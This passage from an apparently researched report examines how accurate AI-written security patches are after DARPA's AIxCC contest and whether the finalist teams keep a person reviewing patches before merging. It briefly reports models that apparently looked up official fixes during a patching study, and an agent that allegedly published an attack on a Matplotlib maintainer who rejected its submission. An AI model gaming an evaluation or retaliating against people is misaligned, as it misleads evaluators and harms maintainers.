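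Even the best combination got about one plausible patch in five wrong. Across all ten combinations, the team found 145 wrong patches and grouped them by error, with some in more than one group. The most common error, found in 55 patches, was changing or breaking normal behaviour, which rerunning a PoV cannot detect. There were also 38 patches that treated the symptom and 28 that added a check that was too weak. Team Atlanta had earlier written that semantic correctness "remains subjective", but its reviewers disagreed about only four patches.

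The team also tried choosing among agents by showing a language model several plausible patches for the same vulnerability and asking it to pick the best. The patches it picked were at least as good overall as those of the best single agent in the group. Three candidates were enough, and adding more did not reliably help. Atlantis took the first plausible patch in 2025, so having a model choose among several would be a cheap improvement.

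A larger and more recent test, on different vulnerabilities, gave much worse results. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on six newly disclosed flaws in software such as Linux and Chrome. The company chose flaws whose repair needed changes in several places, and it gave the models misleading advice in some of the prompts. It analysed 6,080 patches, after excluding 400 attempts in which a model appeared to have looked up the official fix:

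- 26 percent fixed the flaw cleanly.
- 20 percent fixed it but changed unrelated behaviour.
- 54 percent left it open, created a new vulnerability, or both.

The share of clean fixes rose to 31 percent when all the advice was correct and fell to 15 percent when it was wrong. These figures are not evidence that models got worse after February, because the flaws were harder and 1Password graded all the remaining attempts, while Team Atlanta's 80 percent covers only patches that had passed the automatic checks. 1Password later added that, according to feedback it received, its default settings and cost limits may have held the models back.

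More than a third of the patches that closed the vulnerability were fragile because they blocked the known route to the dangerous code but left that code in place. In Spring AI, a Java toolkit, both models often neutralised certain characters in the user's input instead of replacing the component that ran the input as code, which was the proper fix. When asked about the results, Anthropic recommended testing patches by running them instead of only inspecting them, and keeping experts as the final reviewers for now.

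## Whether the teams want a person to review the patches

"No human in the loop" could mean that a system writes patches unaided, that it also proposes them to a project, or even that they are merged before anyone has read them. AIxCC tested only the first, since no maintainer had to decide whether to merge a patch. Andrew Carney, who managed the contest for DARPA, said on OpenSSF's podcast *What's in the SOSS?* (2026) that the aim was to show a maintainer a reachable bug and "a candidate patch".

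One finalist's company has since argued publicly against publishing unreviewed patches. The best evidence of the other teams' views is how they handled patches when they used their systems on real projects.

### Theori

In *Xint's Auto-Remediation Approach*, Leano (2026) writes on Xint's behalf that in complex codebases an autonomous agent "should not be publishing code changes without human review". Xint is an AI security platform that Theori's founders went on to build. It lists third place in AIxCC in its company history, and Theori's *Announcing Xint Code* (2025) presents Xint's code scanner as building on that result.

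Xint designed its product around this view. For each flaw, the customer gets an explanation and a proposed patch, but no button that submits the patch to the project as a pull request. An engineer has to copy the code across, and Leano expects the engineer to read it while doing so. The engineer then merges the patch, tests it and reruns the original attack to check that it fails. According to Leano, this often takes less than 30 minutes of human time per bug, compared with days or weeks before. Copying the code makes the engineer more likely to read it, but a hurried engineer can still paste it without reading it. Xint says it is leaving out the button "for now".

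Leano's argument is partly practical. To test a patch, an outside service needs a working copy of the customer's build environment, and Leano estimates that setting one up would take manual work 90 percent of the time. Many codebases also have tests that already fail or fail occasionally, which makes it hard to determine automatically whether a patch broke anything. The finalists had an easier job in AIxCC because the organisers supplied a working build for every challenge.

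Leano reports that about 80 percent of Xint's patches fixed the flaw without causing new problems in initial tests, and that the rest neither fixed anything nor did any harm. Xint has not disclosed how many patches it tested, what kinds of flaws they addressed or who judged the results. Leano compares the figure with a 54 percent failure rate from "Off-by-1 Labs", the 1Password study's result for deliberately difficult flaws, and credits Xint's better result to the quality of its bug reports. But entirely correct advice raised the share of clean fixes in the 1Password study only to 31 percent, so most of the gap between 31 and 80 percent probably has another cause, such as easier bugs or more lenient grading.

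Xint has a commercial interest in leaving merging and testing to the customer's engineers, because it sells the scan and the retest and can't easily test patches inside a customer's systems. But it is also turning down a feature that Leano says competitors are advertising. Leano says customers can decide whether to require review, but calls skipping it a gamble. Xint says that both people and AI review all of its own code.

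### Trail of Bits

Trail of Bits advertises autonomy more strongly. On its *Buttercup* product page, it says the system runs with "no human in the loop, from discovery through a validated patch". A validated patch has passed the automatic checks, so the claim does not extend to merging. In a post after the final, Trail of Bits called Buttercup "production-ready", but specifically for finding vulnerabilities. It was also proud that Buttercup had submitted the longest patch of the contest, at over 300 lines, and took this as a sign that the system could make substantial fixes safely.

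On the OpenSSF podcast, Michael Brown, Buttercup's lead designer, recalled expecting patching to be much harder and the success rate to be much lower. Brown attributed the better results to the team giving the models small, focused problems with plenty of context, and compared the models to a junior developer, who will usually do better at fixing one bug than at building a whole application. Brown added that the models had already seen the open-source programs during training, which made the task easier. They would not have that advantage on a company's private code.

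In these statements, the teams don't say whether a person should read a patch before it is merged, but Trail of Bits involved people heavily in its next large project, Patch the Planet, which it started with OpenAI in June 2026. Dozens of its engineers direct AI models to look for bugs in open-source projects, then sort through the results and work on fixes with the maintainers. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* reports that maintainers had merged 37 of the 64 pull requests made to 19 projects in the first week.

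That is 58 percent, but it is not a success rate for autonomous patches, because engineers had vetted the work, some of the other 27 requests were still under consideration, and many of the changes added tests, scanning tools or features instead of fixing vulnerabilities. The models were also OpenAI's, and Trail of Bits does not mention Buttercup in the post. Trail of Bits writes that finding bugs has become the easy part, and that the harder work now is confirming them, judging how serious they are, writing patches that maintainers will accept and coordinating disclosure.

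### Team Atlanta

After winning, Team Atlanta gave $2 million of its prize to its laboratory at Georgia Tech, partly to keep running Atlantis on open-source projects. The competition version needed more than 20 cloud machines, so the team built OSS-CRS, a framework that can run parts of Atlantis and other systems on one computer. *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes running it on eight projects for up to 24 hours each, with a language-model budget of $50 per project. It found ten new bugs, three of them serious.

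A language model wrote a patch for each bug, and the framework ran the usual automatic checks. The team then "manually reviewed all patches" before sending any to maintainers. When Chin and colleagues wrote the paper, maintainers had fixed three of the bugs, confirmed one and not yet responded about the other six. The paper gives no count of patches that the reviewers rejected or corrected, so it is unclear how much the review achieved. It is also unclear whether the three fixes used the team's patches. By April 2026, the total had grown to 25 vulnerabilities in 16 projects, including the programming language PHP.

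The team read every patch, but it does not seem to have said that everyone should. OpenSSF went further. It cited the 630 patches that Team Atlanta had read by hand for its test of newer coding agents, and wrote that the research "validates the necessity of having a human in the loop". Zhang and colleagues call for better ways to evaluate whether a patch is semantically correct, and suggest a contest in which systems attack each other's patches. Either might eventually replace some of the reading, but their study doesn't propose a method that could do so now.

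Taesoo Kim, who leads Team Atlanta, has described AI mainly as an adviser. In The Record's *DARPA announces $4 million winner of AI code review competition* (2025), Kim imagined an agent that gives a developer security advice and feedback, which leaves the decision to the developer. On the OpenSSF podcast, Kim was more willing to replace people with agents for smart contracts, which are programs that handle transactions on a blockchain. Four of Kim's students were trying to build a business that applies the team's techniques to these contracts, and Kim said agents could cut an audit from weeks of human work to hours. But such an audit looks for flaws, and Kim was not discussing who should approve the repairs.

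Kim also said that Samsung, which had engineers on the team, began using the system on its internal and open-source projects right after the contest. He did not say what rules Samsung has for merging patches into its own code.

### The other four finalists

Fuzzing Brain, 42-b3yond-6ug, Shellphish and Lacrosse do not appear to have published a view on human review. Jeff Diecks, who leads OpenSSF's work on AIxCC, said in another episode of the OpenSSF podcast that Fuzzing Brain had worked on the printing system CUPS and 42-b3yond-6ug on the Linux kernel. He said maintainers had accepted patches from both teams, and OpenSSF had arranged for a kernel maintainer to advise 42-b3yond-6ug on improving its system.

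Diecks also described a discussion in the group where the finalists now meet. Some projects had felt that sending an AI-written patch straight into their pull request queue was too aggressive. The group suggested instead opening an issue that explains what the system found and how, with the patch attached for the maintainer to consider. Diecks said the teams were still learning from one another how best "to keep humans in the mix".

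The only evidence about Shellphish and Lacrosse is how all seven teams helped disclose the real bugs their systems found during the contest. According to OpenSSF, the security company Ada Logics reproduced 27 issues, and those involved verified every bug before reporting it to a project. In several cases they included a system's patch with the report. OpenSSF describes people checking that the bugs were real, not reviewing the patches for mistakes. The organisers also coordinated the process, so it is weak evidence of what Shellphish or Lacrosse would do on their own.

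### The argument from speed

The case for less review starts with the speed and cost of the systems. In DARPA's *AIxCC* (2025), a podcast episode, officials said the systems averaged 45 minutes per patch and about $152 per successful task. DARPA's director, Stephen Winchell, called the insecurity of old software a problem "beyond human scale". A known flaw leaves users exposed until somebody fixes it, attackers have AI too, and many important projects depend on a few volunteers. If a person must read every patch, the correct ones are delayed along with the wrong ones. Patch the Planet turned up hundreds of bugs in its first week, and volunteers probably could not keep up with that rate for long.

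Some of the reports Carney relayed from the teams described patches nearly identical to the ones maintainers eventually committed, so waiting for the maintainers gained little. Carney would like to see more automated patching in ordinary development tools. Kathleen Fisher, then the director of the DARPA office behind the contest, said the technology was "the worst it's ever going to be". But neither of them proposed merging patches that nobody had read.

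The usual reply is that if patches become cheap, the scarce resource becomes the time of people who can judge them. In Zhang and colleagues' test of two reference patchers, running Claude Code on the final's 63 vulnerabilities cost $119.53, or about $2 each. Checking its patches by hand took a person-week. Assuming a 40-hour week, that is about 45 minutes for each of the 53 vulnerabilities with a patch that passed the automatic checks. (Both averages are this report's calculations.) The experts therefore needed about as long to check a patch as the contest's systems needed to produce one. A project's own maintainers might be faster because they know the code, but a cheaper or quicker model would not shorten their review.

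Maintainers were already struggling with AI-written submissions. Chin and colleagues recount that curl closed its bug bounty, which paid outsiders for reporting flaws, after AI-written reports of unconfirmed flaws overwhelmed its reviewers. FFmpeg's maintainers complained that Google sent them valid bugs without patches. A system that supplies both a PoV and a patch would address both complaints, but only if the maintainer can trust the patch. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) reports that smaller projects fear what will happen when agents reach them. It also describes an agent that allegedly published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the plotting library Matplotlib, after Shambaugh rejected its submission.

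Review also does not always cause the delay. When Trail of Bits privately reported a group of flaws in the web library aiohttp, the maintainers wrote and merged all eight fixes themselves within hours. Team Atlanta was still waiting for a first reply on six of its ten bugs. That delay came before anyone had assessed a patch, so letting maintainers skip the review would not shorten it.

Trail of Bits and Team Atlanta have dealt with the shortage by having their own experts check the work before a maintainer sees it, and OpenSSF plans to offer similar help. This saves maintainers time, but people still have to do the review. Trail of Bits needed dozens of engineers to cover 19 projects in a week, and OSS-Fuzz alone has more than 1,000 projects. DARPA has offered each finalist up to $200,000 more, in steps of $10,000, for bringing its system into critical software. That money could pay for reviewers,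 but it also encourages the teams to submit more patches.

No finalist appears to have proposed letting some kinds of patches through unread. Leano's warning is about complex codebases, which might leave room for exceptions in simple ones, but Xint treats every patch the same way. Brown's comments on small, focused problems suggest where an exemption could start, although Brown was only explaining why the models had done well. The best candidates would be short repairs, such as adding a missing bounds check, which the reference patchers mostly got right. However, exempting these would save reviewers the least time because they are also the quickest to read.
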